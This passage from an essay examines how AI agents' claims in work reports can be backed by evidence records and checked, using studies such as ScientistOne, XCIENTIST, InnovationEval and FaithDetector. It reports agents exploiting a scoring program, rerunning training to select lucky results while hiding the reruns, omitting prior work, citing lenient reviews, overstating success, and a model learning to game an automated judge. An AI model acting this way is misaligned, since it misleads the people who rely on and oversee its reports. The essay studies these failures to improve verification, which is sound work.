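| Inputs | Commits 2b90 and 7f3a; `before.xml` (hash 5d1c), `after.xml` (hash e08a); `tests.txt`, the list of tests found in 2b90 (hash 31f7); the folder of test code (hash a94b in both commits); the machine's software image (hash 77b2). |
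| Procedure | Run `compare.py` (hash c41f). It checks that `before.xml` has a result for every name in `tests.txt`, matches the two reports by name, and prints every test that passed before and did not pass after. |
| Result | 410 tests passed both times and 2 failed both times. No test was skipped or missing. The program printed no names. |
| Assumptions | None of the 412 tests is flaky. The test program reports outcomes correctly. |
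| Refuted by | Any test that passes on 2b90 and fails, is skipped or is missing on 7f3a. |

The hash of the test code detects changes that matching tests by name would miss. An agent can weaken a test without renaming it, for example by deleting the line that checks the answer, and a comparison by name will then treat the two versions as the same test. If the test folder has the same hash in both commits, the tests are identical.

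The weakest entry is the assumption about flaky tests, which only repeated runs of both versions could check.

A report with a table like this beside every sentence would be unreadable, so the agent should keep the records in a separate file and link to them. If one line of a diff is enough to check a claim, the agent still needs to give only the line number.

### Four tests of validity

An agent can fill in all seven fields and still have a worthless record. A valid record should pass four tests.

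**The evidence must cover the full scope of the claim**, so $S(c) \subseteq S(E)$, where $S(c)$ is the scope of the claim and $S(E)$ is the scope of the evidence. Min and colleagues required this for a justified "no", and it is equally necessary for an average over "all runs".

**The evidence suffices.** With $R$ for the recorded result and $A$ for the assumptions, the claim has to follow from them together:

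$$R \cup A \models c$$

An agent could pass this test trivially by listing the claim itself as an assumption. So any assumption that a competent reader could doubt needs its own record, as bridging premises do.

**Someone else can rerun the procedure** using only the record and its inputs, and get the same result within a stated tolerance. Trying this often reveals an input the agent forgot to list, such as a setting that existed only on its own machine.

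**The procedure would have given a different result if the claim were false.** Suppose `compare.py` searches the reports for the word "FAILED", but the test program writes "fail". The script prints nothing even when there are failures, so its result is meaningless. The other three tests would miss this, because the reports are complete, an empty list of regressions would establish the claim, and anyone can rerun the script and get the same empty list.

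To apply it, someone plants known regressions:

1. Copy the new code and choose three tests that passed on both versions.
2. Make one fail, mark another as skipped and delete the third.
3. Run the test suite and the comparison on this copy.
4. Check that the comparison prints exactly those three names, and that it prints none for the unaltered code.

Matching scopes is part of sufficiency, because evidence about half the tests can't establish a claim about all of them. It deserves a separate check because a program can do it by comparing two lists of names, while judging sufficiency requires understanding the subject. Models are also prone to mismatching scopes, as the CROWN-QA results showed.

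The fourth test resembles a demand that the philosopher Deborah Mayo makes of scientific evidence. She holds that data support a claim only if the test that produced them would probably have exposed the claim if it were false.

What to plant depends on the claim. Breaking a test shows whether the comparison detects failures, which is enough for "no tests regressed". "Nothing broke" also requires breaking the program to see whether any test fails. For the 8 percent claim, the agent could add a pause that makes every new run 5 percent longer. The measured saving should then shrink to about 3.4 percent, since $0.92 \times 1.05 = 0.966$. For a causal claim, the agent could run the same configuration on both sides of the comparison, which should show no difference beyond chance.

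Planted faults give a lower bound on the procedure's power to detect faults of the same kind. If it catches all of 20 independently planted faults, we can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least $0.05^{1/20}$, or 86 percent, of such faults.

### What existing standards supply

Formats already exist for parts of such a record. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, describes where things came from in terms of entities (such as files), activities (such as running a script) and agents (people, organizations or software). A PROV record of the test comparison could show that the activity "compare" used `before.xml` and `after.xml` and generated `regressions.txt`, and that the coding agent was responsible for the activity.

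PROV covers a result's inputs and history. It also lets an author attach a plan with the intended steps, which can serve as the procedure. It has no standard terms for a claim's scope or for what would refute it. A developer can add such fields, but other people's software won't be able to interpret them. The PROV record of a script that searches for the wrong word would also look the same as the record of a correct one.

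The in-toto project's attestation framework is a specification for "verifiable claims about any aspect of how a piece of software is produced". An attestation identifies the software by hash, gives the type of statement, and makes the statement in that type's format. A signature lets readers detect later changes, although some tools, such as the one from the software company Gradle, make signing optional. The project says the framework is still under development.

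A signature can't show that the original statement was true. An early version of SLSA, a security standard that uses in-toto's format, defined provenance as a claim that a "builder" produced some software by a given recipe from given materials. Anyone relying on that claim has to trust the builder to have recorded this faithfully. If the coding agent is the builder, the signature guarantees only that nobody has altered the agent's account since it was signed.

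In-toto's test result type is the closest it has to "no tests regressed". The Go implementation documented on pkg.go.dev has six fields: an overall result, the configuration, a web link, and lists of the tests that passed, failed or gave a warning. It has no list for skipped tests. In the earlier example, 21 of 2,400 tests were skipped and eight were deleted. A reader with one attestation for each version could find all 29 by comparing names, but couldn't tell which were skipped and which were deleted.

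The browser project Chromium uses a more detailed format that separates tests that failed from tests that crashed, stopped early or never ran. According to its comments, a crash is inconclusive and a failure may be a flake.

An in-toto test result also describes a single run, while a regression is a difference between two runs. Two signed test results would therefore be good inputs for the record above, but the agent would still have to supply the comparison, the assumptions and the observation that would refute the claim.

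### ScientistOne

Two research systems from 2026 attach evidence to claims as they work. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe a Google system that reads the literature, develops a solution to a problem and writes a paper about it. They propose a standard, Chain-of-Evidence, that requires every claim to trace through recorded steps to a source. A citation must lead to an existing work that says what the paper claims it says, a number must lead to a recorded output, and a description of a method must lead to the code. A conclusion must follow from other supported claims.

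ScientistOne first writes a draft that tags every factual claim with a particular file or log line. An ordinary program checks that the tagged items exist and that the main score is right, and a language model looks for contradictions and overclaims. The system rewrites the draft until no problems remain or their number stops falling. It then composes the paper and checks each claim against its source again. Finally, it removes the tags, so readers of the finished paper don't see the pointers.

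Meng and colleagues compared it with four other systems on five computer-systems problems, such as cutting the cost of moving data between clouds. All five systems used the same language model, and each wrote 15 papers. Four audits checked whether

1. rerunning the submitted code gives the reported score;
2. the code breaks the rules of the task, for instance by exploiting the scoring program;
3. the cited works exist;
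4. the method in the paper is the one in the code.

| System | Score reproduced | Code breaks the rules | References that don't exist | Method matches code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
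| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

(Meng and colleagues advise against comparing AI Scientist-v2 with the others on the second and fourth audits, because it was a poor fit for these tasks.)

Many of the failed reruns lacked information that an evidence record would have required. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs needed helper files that weren't in the submission, so the inputs were incomplete. In four of AI Scientist-v2's failures, the paper reported the score of a different version of the code. One paper reported 25.39, but the submitted version scored 22.79.

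The zero for rule-breaking in ScientistOne's row is too low. In one task, a program could raise its score by shuffling data between columns, which the scoring program didn't check. ScientistOne, DeepScientist and AI-Researcher each found this exploit independently. Language models judged each paper five times, and a violation counted only if a majority of the votes identified it. AI-Researcher's exploit was counted, but DeepScientist's got two votes and ScientistOne's got one, so neither was counted. The exploit was an accidental planting test, in which the audit caught one of three known cases. Meng and colleagues disclose this and say that the true failure rates of all the systems are probably higher than the audits show.

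For ScientistOne alone, they also report a *claim provenance rate*, the share of numerical claims that match the log line in their tag. Of 639 claims, 627 matched (98.1 percent). Most of the 12 failures were extraction errors, such as reading "80GB GPU" as an experimental result, and at most four were real mismatches.

This rate is less reassuring than it sounds, because the check accepts differences of up to 5 percent and compares only the two numbers. A claimed accuracy of 0.95 would match a logged 0.91. A claim would also pass if the writer took a value from the wrong experiment and tagged the line it came from, and most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found were errors of that kind. None of the four audits tests conclusions. Meng and colleagues list testing conclusions as an open problem, and note that phrases such as "near-optimal" can get past the system's own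 checks.

### XCIENTIST

XCIENTIST, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, specifies in advance what an experiment must produce. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call these requirements *validation contracts*. A contract gives a stage's goals, input files, required outputs and condition for finishing. One AI agent does the work, but it can't complete a stage just by writing a progress summary. A separate validator inspects the resulting files and sends back anything that falls short.

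Every method that XCIENTIST proposes consists of named components, and the code needs a switch to turn each one off. The plan must include one experiment per component, with only that component turned off, so anyone can see which causal tests are missing. In one project, XCIENTIST raised the quality score of a memory system for AI agents from 0.306 to 0.391. Some of the component tests were unavailable, so the evidence supports crediting the gain to the complete memory system, but not to any particular part of it.

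Wang and colleagues define *claim drift* as an unresolved mismatch between a claim that a system still presents as supported and the evidence it cites. In one XCIENTIST run, the plan was to add a correction to an existing traffic-forecasting model, but the code replaced the model. Crediting the resulting score to the planned correction would have been claim drift. Later versions restored the original model.

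The audit covered three such relations: between cited literature and the idea, between the idea and the code, and between the experiments and the conclusion. A language model sorted each claim as supported, drifted ($D$) or unverifiable ($U$) from the available records. With $N$ claims in total, the claim drift rate is

$$\text{CDR} = \frac{D + U}{N}$$

Over three tasks and three relations, XCIENTIST's rates ranged from 3.6 to 16.7 percent, and those of three comparison systems from 10 to 100 percent. XCIENTIST had the lowest rate in all nine comparisons. But the name of the measure is misleading, because most of what it counts is missing evidence. Adding up the published counts gives:

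| System | Claims checked | Confirmed drift | Unverifiable | Drift found later among the unverifiable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 8 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 10 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 16 |
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 1 |

(A claim counts once for each relation it needs.)

XCIENTIST and EvoScientist both have confirmed drift rates of just under 1 percent. The last column comes from a wider search, in which the model GPT-6 Astra looked for more evidence on all 198 unverifiable claims and classified most of them as supported. Including the newly found cases, drift rises to 8.1 percent for EvoScientist (9 of 111) and 1.1 percent for XCIENTIST (4 of 362). EvoScientist's initial figure was therefore low partly because the records contained too little evidence to detect its mismatches.

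These labels are uncertain. Human reviewers checked 20 of the original labels and changed six to supported: five from unverifiable, after recovering missing files, and one from drifted. The comparison also favours XCIENTIST, since its developers designed it to keep the kind of records they looked for in their audit. The audit doesn't show whether the contracts or some other part of the system caused the difference.

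### Costly and noisy reruns

The most practical objection to evidence records is the time it takes to rerun the work they describe. Repeating the invented agent's ten training runs would take 34 hours of machine time. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that AI systems produce research faster than they can verify it. One system wrote 100 papers in 228 hours, and nobody will rerun the work behind all of them.

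But a reader seldom has to repeat everything. Recomputing the 8 percent from the results file takes less than a second. For the training runs themselves, the reader can repeat one pair chosen at random, provided that the agent published the hash of its results before it knew which pair. To turn no change into an 8 percent saving by falsifying a single pair, the agent would have to shift that pair by 40 points, which would look odd. If it falsified more pairs by smaller amounts, a random choice would be more likely to hit one of them. (Sampling won't work for "no tests regressed", but most test suites are much cheaper to run than a training job.)

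Reruns also give varying results. Meng and colleagues ran each scoring program five times and accepted a reported score $s$ if it was close enough to the average $\bar{s}$ of those runs, given their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\frac{|s - \bar{s}|}{|\bar{s}|} \le \max\left(1\%,\; \frac{3\sigma}{|\bar{s}|}\right)$$

One paper reported 3,311, but the reruns averaged 3,214, a gap of 3 percent that was just outside the tolerance. This audit was abandoned for one of the five tasks because the score depended partly on running time, which depends on the hardware.

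A tolerance makes reruns possible, but it also limits what they can refute. The invented agent's five percentages have a standard deviation of 5.7 points. If another party trained five new pairs with new seeds, the 95 percent prediction interval for their mean would run from an 18 percent saving to a 2 percent slowdown, assuming roughly normal variation. So a rerun could find a slight slowdown without contradicting the original result. An interval this wide is a reason to run more pairs or claim less, and the agent can calculate it before writing the sentence.

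### Who checks the procedure?

A record may also prove little if the agent that makes the claim wrote the procedure. For example, AutoResearchClaw came with its own copy of one scoring program, with a change that the official version lacked, so the two programs gave the same solution different scores.

The remedy is to give the agent as little control over the procedure as possible. The reader can use a standard comparison program instead of the agent's script, and can choose the planted regressions after the agent has submitted its work. A second AI agent is a less useful validator than a fixed program because it may miss the same errors as the first. The judges that mostly overlooked the column-shuffling exploit were also language models.

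If `compare.py` needs checking, so does the planting test that checks it, and so on, but the checks get smaller at each step. The claim depends on 824 test outcomes, the script that compares them might be 20 lines long, and the planting test ends with three names that a person can read. A standard comparison program also needs checking only once for all the reports that use it.

The regress of evidence stops where a competent reader has no particular reason for doubt, even if the reader can't be certain. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) can insert a backdoor that appears in no source code. A reader who suspects the agent of tampering with the compiler needs a different machine to check the work on, because a longer record won't help.

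### No sustained twofold acceleration

In September 2026, Anthropic published a finding that is much harder to support than anything in the invented report. The company's safety policy requires it to monitor whether AI is speeding up its AI research. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5.5, the company reports that its internal measures of the pace of development "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration".

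The claim is an aggregate, because the pace of development has to be computed from many pieces of work. It is also negative, and "AI-attributable" makes it causal:

$$A = \frac{\text{pace with AI}}{\text{pace the company would have had without AI}}$$

The measures don't show $A$ reaching 2 for a sustained period. Nobody can observe the denominator of $A$, because Anthropic can't repeat the summer of 2026 without its models.

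Comparing the pace before and after isn't enough. Suppose a company's pace is 1.2 times that of the year before. Meanwhile, its staff has grown by half, which alone would have multiplied the pace by 1.5, and the remaining problems have become harder, which alone would have cut the pace to 0.4 of its former level. The AI-attributable acceleration is then $A = 1.2/(1.5 \times 0.4) = 2$, although the measured pace rose only 20 percent.

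Besides the internal measures, the summary cites Anthropic's judgment that the model remains far from substituting for its research scientists and engineers. That judgment is relevant, but a tool can double people's pace without replacing any of them. The summary also cites outside testing, whose findings Anthropic describes as consistent with its own. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and the nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

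METR (2026) assessed whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Its evidence included tests on five tasks during ten business days of access. One was a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR was not paid for the work. It drafted the summary of its findings, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

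METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Tests of this sort show what a model can do on a contained problem. Drawing conclusions from them about the company's overall pace requires a further assumption about how much of its work resembles the tests. "Consistent with" is also a weak claim, because the results of a test that couldn't have detected a twofold acceleration would be consistent with the finding too.

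Set against the evidence record, the executive summary looks like this:

| Field | In the executive summary | What a reader would still need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | No sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration | A definition of "pace", and how long "sustained" is |
| Scope | The pace of development | Which teams and which months |
| Inputs | "Internal measures" | The names of the measures and the data |
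| Procedure | Empty | How Anthropic separated AI's effect from staff, computing power and harder problems |
| Result | Below the threshold | The estimate and its uncertainty, since 1.1 and 1.9 are very different findings |
| Assumptions | Empty | What the pace would have been without AI |
| Refuted by | Implied: a sustained doubling due to AI | A measurement that would count as one |

An executive summary has no room for all this, but each entry could be a link. If some of the data has to stay confidential, an outside evaluator with access could rerun the analysis and publish the result.

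In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic stated that the model "does not cross our threshold for dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". The September sentence is more cautious because it reports only what the measures did not show. How informative it is depends on the power of the measures.

Anthropic could fill in part of the causal gap with an experiment that assigns tasks at random to staff with and without AI and compares the times. This would measure the speed-up on single tasks, which can be much larger than the speed-up of a whole project. If coding takes 40 percent of a project's time and AI makes coding five times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of only $1/(0.6 + 0.08)$, or about 1.47.

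Analysts could also run a limited version of the planting test here by doubling Anthropic's figures for the last few months and rerunning the analysis. If the analysis missed the doubling, its negative result would mean very little. If it detected the doubling, that would show that the statistics work, but not that the figures would have doubled if the pace of research had.

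## Where checking a report claim by claim breaks down

Suppose an agent does better than that executive summary and attaches a complete, valid record to every claim in its report. It seems to follow that a reader may rely on the report. The argument needs four premises:

1. A report is the sum of its claims, so anyone who checks every claim has checked the report.
2. The agent has left out nothing that would change the reader's conclusion.
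3. Checkers can tell supported claims from unsupported ones. (A valid pointer is little use to a reader who can't find out that it is valid.)
4. Readers follow the pointers, or somebody does so for them.

### Splitting a report into atomic claims

If a report is just a series of claims joined by "and", it is true exactly when every claim is true, so confirming each claim confirms the whole report. Splitting the text also means that a whole sentence isn't marked wrong because of one false part. FActScore, a 2023 method that Yang and colleagues cite as a precedent, divides a text into atomic claims, each with a single piece of information, and compares each claim with a chosen source.

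But the logic only works for claims that are certainly true, and most evidence leaves some doubt. If a report has 25 claims, each with a 98 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 25 are right is $0.98^{25}$, or about 60 percent. The philosopher David Makinson called this the paradox of the preface in 1965. An author can have good grounds for every statement in a book and still have good grounds to expect a mistake somewhere in it.

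Careless splitting also loses information:

| What the agent wrote | After splitting | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Only the new run with seed 5 spiked" | "The new run with seed 5 spiked" | The other nine runs did not spike |
| "Most of the failing tests need a network" | "Test A needs a network", "Test B needs a network" | How many tests failed in all |
| "The new code was faster on the same machine" | "The old code took 200 minutes", "The new code took 176 minutes" | Both ran on one machine |
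| "The tests pass if the cache is off" | "The tests pass", "The cache is off" | The tests may fail with the cache on |

A careful splitter can avoid this by writing the missing part as a separate claim. For example, "No other run spiked" is a negative claim that a reader can check against the list of runs. But this only recovers relations the agent stated. Readers also combine claims that the agent never connected, and a report with 25 claims has 300 possible pairs.

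In the next example, a true claim and a true pair of claims suggest opposite conclusions. An agent times ten training runs on the old code and ten on the new, some with a small model and some with a large one:

| | Small runs | Large runs | Average of all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old code | 8 runs of 10 hours | 2 runs of 40 hours | 16 hours |
| New code | 2 runs of 9 hours | 8 runs of 36 hours | 30.6 hours |

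The small runs are 10 percent faster on the new code, and so are the large ones. Yet the average run takes 91 percent longer:

$$\frac{8 \times 10 + 2 \times 40}{10} = 16 \qquad\qquad \frac{2 \times 9 + 8 \times 36}{10} = 30.6$$

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because the new code ran mostly large jobs. The old code would have averaged 34 hours on the same mix of jobs, so the change in mix raised the average from 16 to 34 hours, and the change in code lowered it to 30.6.

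Each of these figures could have a perfect evidence record. If the agent reports only the average, the reader will probably reject a change that speeds up every job. If it reports only the two 10 percent gains, whoever pays for the computers will expect a lower bill, even though the total rose from 160 hours to 306.

Reporting all three figures helps, but the reader still needs to know why the mix changed. If the team had planned to train larger models anyway, the fair comparison is between 34 hours and 30.6 hours. If the new code uses less memory and people started larger jobs because of it, the extra hours are an effect of the new code. The reader can't tell from the run times which of these happened. The agent could add a claim about the mix and its cause, but only if it realizes that the reader needs one.

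### What the agent leaves out

No agent can include everything in a report, and nobody would want to read one that did. The best defence of the premise about omissions is that an agent can explicitly claim to have left out nothing of a particular kind. It can write "these are all the runs I started" or "these are all the tests that got worse", and back the claim with a completeness statement. A reader can then check for omissions of that kind.

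This works for kinds of things that someone can list, but "everything relevant" isn't one of them, because relevance depends on what the reader is about to decide. In an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. Both statements may be true, but readers conclude that the student is no good at philosophy, because they assume that a cooperative writer would have said so if he were good at it. With an agent's report, the same assumption leads to a favorable conclusion. When the agent mentions no problems, readers infer that there were none worth mentioning. A reader of the AgentSWE report, which omitted four regressions, might have made that inference.

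Epoch AI, a research organization, found a more deliberate kind of omission with InnovationEval, which tests whether AI agents can discover a new machine-learning technique on their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence that they can't. A summary with the same title (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes what the agents did and how they wrote it up.

Two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a method of post-training (further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text) that beat a strong baseline. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

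When the agents stopped making progress, both began repeating nearly identical training runs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who discuss the case, add that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset. Chance makes some runs better than others, so submitting the best one can make a useless method look good. The transcripts show that both models recognized this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns at all.

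Little of the claimed progress remained after Owen and Bye had examined it. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. A generous assessment credited Sol's method with 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but the method also slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye counted only the legitimate part and compared scores at similar training times, 15 percent was left. (The drop from 35 to 15 doesn't measure the effect of selection alone, since the second figure also allows for the slower training.)

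A calculation shows how much selection can add. Suppose a method does nothing, scores on each dataset vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the variation is normal and independent. The agent has four datasets and reports its average score over them. The table gives the average improvement that it can expect from luck:

| Runs | Best run chosen separately for each dataset | Single run with the best average |
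| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 1.9 points |

Choosing the best run separately for each of the four datasets produces twice the illusory gain of choosing one run for all four, because a single run's good and bad luck partly cancel out. An agent that picks the best score in each column keeps only the good luck and probably reports an average that no run achieved.

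A claim-by-claim check could easily pass such a report. Each score appears in the log of a real run of the method the agent describes. Owen and Bye write that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". An aggregate claim about "all runs" would have forced the agent to list them, but the log of a single run is complete evidence for a claim about that run's score.

Keeping the best of several attempts is often sensible. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of repeated attempts by coding agents at one task, distinguishes picking a good piece of work, which takes only a few attempts if someone first checks that each kept to the rules, from deciding which agent or setup is better, which takes tens of runs. The study also tested the work on data from a later year, where the gains were smaller than on the data used for tuning. An agent can therefore honestly choose the best of ten runs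 if it states that there were ten and reports the chosen run's result on fresh data. For the useless method in the table, the expected gain on fresh data is zero.

In both write-ups, the InnovationEval agents also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their own reasoning showed that they had built on it. Owen and Bye later tested GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra based its method on a partial version of SDPO but never mentioned the name, although it had searched the starting code for that name. A reader who checks the description of a method against the code can confirm that the description is accurate without learning that the method is old.

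Even an unfavourable outside opinion can disappear in this way. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* covers an experiment in which agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished conference papers, and the original authors reviewed the results. Before submitting, the agents had run their drafts through several automated reviewing tools, which disagreed. The agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A reader who followed a reference to the favourable review would still have found a genuine review.

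Penalties for false claims can make omissions more common. Suppose a grader scores reports by the share of claims that have support, and an agent has written ten claims, eight of them supported. If the agent deletes the other two, its score rises from 80 to 100 percent, but the reader learns less. One of the deleted claims might have been "a run had a loss spike, and I suspect the learning rate". Yang and colleagues make the same point with a report that said an agent had added a tooltip in seven places, when it had added six and missed a chart button. A good correction keeps the six and flags the button. Withdrawing the whole claim also removes the error, but it leaves the six tooltips the agent did add out of the report.

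One proposed way to test graders is to give them three reports of the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one so hedged that it claims almost nothing. A good grader should give the work the same mark each time and rank the faithful report highest. Grading this way would catch an agent that withdraws claims about work in the record, but not one that never recorded its failed attempts.

### How well a detector finds unfaithful claims

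The most detailed evidence on automated checkers comes from Yang and colleagues. They first studied how agents misreport their work, using conversations in which a user had objected to a claim and the agent had then conceded the point. Of 395 such claims, the records were clear enough to classify 339. A claim can belong to more than one type, so the counts add up to slightly more than that:

| Type of error | Claims | An example from the study |
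| --- | --- | --- |
| **Misreported observations** | **45** | |
| Quantities | 11 | "6 → 14" open tasks, when the folder held ten |
| Actions | 13 | A tooltip on the chart button, where the agent had only imported the code for it |
| Results of checks | 21 | "All clean", from one retained line of a style checker's output |
| **Misattributed evidence** | **28** | |
| Wrong source | 3 | Page code attributed to a component it didn't come from |
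| Wrong object | 13 | An edit to a settings list, credited to the card the user had asked about |
| Wrong version | 12 | "Deployed and healthy", when the healthy version was an older one |
| **Overstated success** | **235** | |
| Completeness | 110 | "Done", after the agent had sent its changes to the wrong repository |
| Conditions | 71 | A search limit raised to 20,000, while the search page still asked for 100 results |
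| Partial results taken as proof | 56 | A plugin that "should start normally", after a test with a stand-in for the real program |
| **Faulty explanations** | **42** | |
| Causes | 25 | The silent audio app |
| Technical rules | 17 | A tool that supposedly prints no closing message in trial mode, though the user had seen one |

Most of these errors involve real work and evidence. The agent that wrote "Done" had passed 225 tests, and the agent that wrote "deployed and healthy" had a real health check. A program that only confirms the cited file exists would accept both. The checker has to notice that the evidence is for another version or covers too few conditions. Overstated success alone accounts for 69 percent of the claims, though these shares may not hold for errors that no user noticed.

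Their finding that 37 percent of reports contain an unfaithful claim comes from a separate sample of 435. One researcher compared each report with the record of the work that preceded it, and another verified the labels:

| Unfaithful claims in the report | Reports | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None found | 273 | 62.8% |
| One | 62 | 14.3% |
| Two | 43 | 9.9% |
| Three or more | 57 | 13.1% |

Of the 162 reports with at least one, 100 had several. The sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, and the records weren't enough to settle every claim, so the rates could be quite different in other settings.

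Their checker, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the record of everything the agent did beforehand, picks out the claims that the record can settle, and looks for each type of error in the taxonomy. The baseline was the same model with the same material and a one-line request to find any unfaithful claims. Yang and colleagues compared the two on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. They publish percentages, and only these counts fit them:

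| | Unfaithful claims caught (of 484) | Unfaithful claims missed | False alarms (among 1,872 faithful claims) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaithDetector | 421 (87%) | 63 | 42 |
| Baseline | 289 (60%) | 195 | 78 |

FaithDetector raised 463 alarms, of which 421 were right, a precision of 91 percent compared with 79 percent for the baseline. In one report, the agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the difference, while the baseline found nothing clearly wrong.

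An 87 percent chance of catching one error doesn't mean an 87 percent chance of catching all of them. If a report has three unfaithful claims and the detections are independent, the detector catches all three with probability

$$0.87^3 \approx 0.66$$

The figure for the baseline is 21 percent. Detections within one report may well not be independent, since one misreading of the log could hide several errors. With the same recall, the chance of catching all three could range from 61 percent if the misses never coincide to 87 percent if they always do.

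The detector is better at clearing whole reports than at finding every error, because one alarm is enough to send the reader back to the record. If detections are independent, about 9 of the 162 affected reports would get no alarm on any of their unfaithful claims. About 4 percent of the reports without alarms would then contain an unfaithful claim, compared with 37 percent of reports accepted without the detector. Even if the detector always caught or missed all of a report's unfaithful claims together, the figure would be only about 8 percent. This is a strong argument for using checkers, at least for claims that a record can settle.

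The comparison excludes claims that the annotators couldn't resolve, which are probably the hardest. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, in which case the true recall is lower. The baseline got only one sentence of instructions, so the gain can't be credited to the taxonomy itself.

Developers may also want to use a detector like FaithDetector to train agents, but this could make the detector less reliable. Yang and colleagues mention a system called Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model predicted what a computer would return after each command and learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from an automated judge went up, but its accuracy didn't. An agent trained to satisfy FaithDetector could likewise learn which overstatements the detector misses.

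### "Not verified" and "false"

FaithDetector raises some false alarms because it requires too much evidence. In one session, the agent reported that the command `npm install`, which downloads the packages a program needs, had created `package-lock.json`. The log showed that the file didn't exist beforehand and that the command had succeeded in the same folder. The command normally creates this file, and the annotators accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never checked whether the file was there.

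The claim was probably true, and the checker had only failed to find one kind of evidence for it. A check can find that the record supports a claim, contradicts it, or leaves it open. If a checker reports the last two with the same word, readers will reject true claims along with false ones.

How much a failed check should count against a claim depends on how often supported claims fail it. In the imagined case, 67 percent of supported claims and 92 percent of unsupported ones go uncertified. A missing certificate is therefore only 1.4 times as likely for an unsupported claim as for a supported one, and should hardly change a reader's mind. FaithDetector flags 87 percent of unfaithful claims and 2.2 percent of faithful ones, so a flag is about 39 times as likely for an unfaithful claim. A reader who sees only "not verified" can't tell whether the claim was flagged or just lacks a certificate.

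Even a correctly flagged claim may be true. Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if it contradicts the records or goes beyond what they establish, and they note that an unsupported claim isn't necessarily untrue. So the 37 percent is the share of reports with at least one contradicted or unsupported claim, and the share with a false claim could be lower. A reader needs to correct a contradicted claim but may only need to run another test for an unsupported one.

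### Whether readers open the pointers

This checking helps only if somebody does it, and readers rarely check ordinary citations. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues found in 2020 that about one in 300 views of a Wikipedia page led to a click on a reference. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that people who saw an AI summary above their Google results clicked on a link in the summary in about 1 percent of visits.

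Citations can nevertheless make people more trusting. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had people ask questions and gave them a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted the answers more when there were citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Because participants chose whether to check, checking may have lowered their trust, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

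None of these people was about to merge code, and a developer who will be responsible for the result has more reason to open a log than someone looking up a fact. But if random citations have the same effect in agents' reports, a report with bad pointers is worse than one with none, because the pointers make readers less likely to doubt the report and check it.

The best defence of pointers is that not every reader has to use them, but this only helps when a report has many readers. Suppose a report has 20 pointers, one of them bad, and a reader opens two at random. The chance of finding the bad one is 10 percent. If 50 people do this independently, the chance that at least one finds it is $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or over 99 percent. Wikipedia benefits from this because a popular article has thousands of readers, and any of them can correct it. An agent's report often has only one reader, whose chance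 of finding the bad pointer is still 10 percent.

A reader working alone can do better by choosing which pointers to open. Yang and colleagues advise concentrating on the claims that decide what to accept, merge or deploy. In the invented report, a developer about to merge the change should check "no tests regressed" before the learning rate. This works only if the agent has made it easy to see which claims matter. In the experiment R&D World covers, one reviewer found the writing so "dense and heavily hedged" that it often hid what the agent had done. Another couldn't quickly separate what was important from noise. An agent that attaches a qualification and a pointer to every clause can satisfy a claim-by-claim checker and still produce an unusable report.

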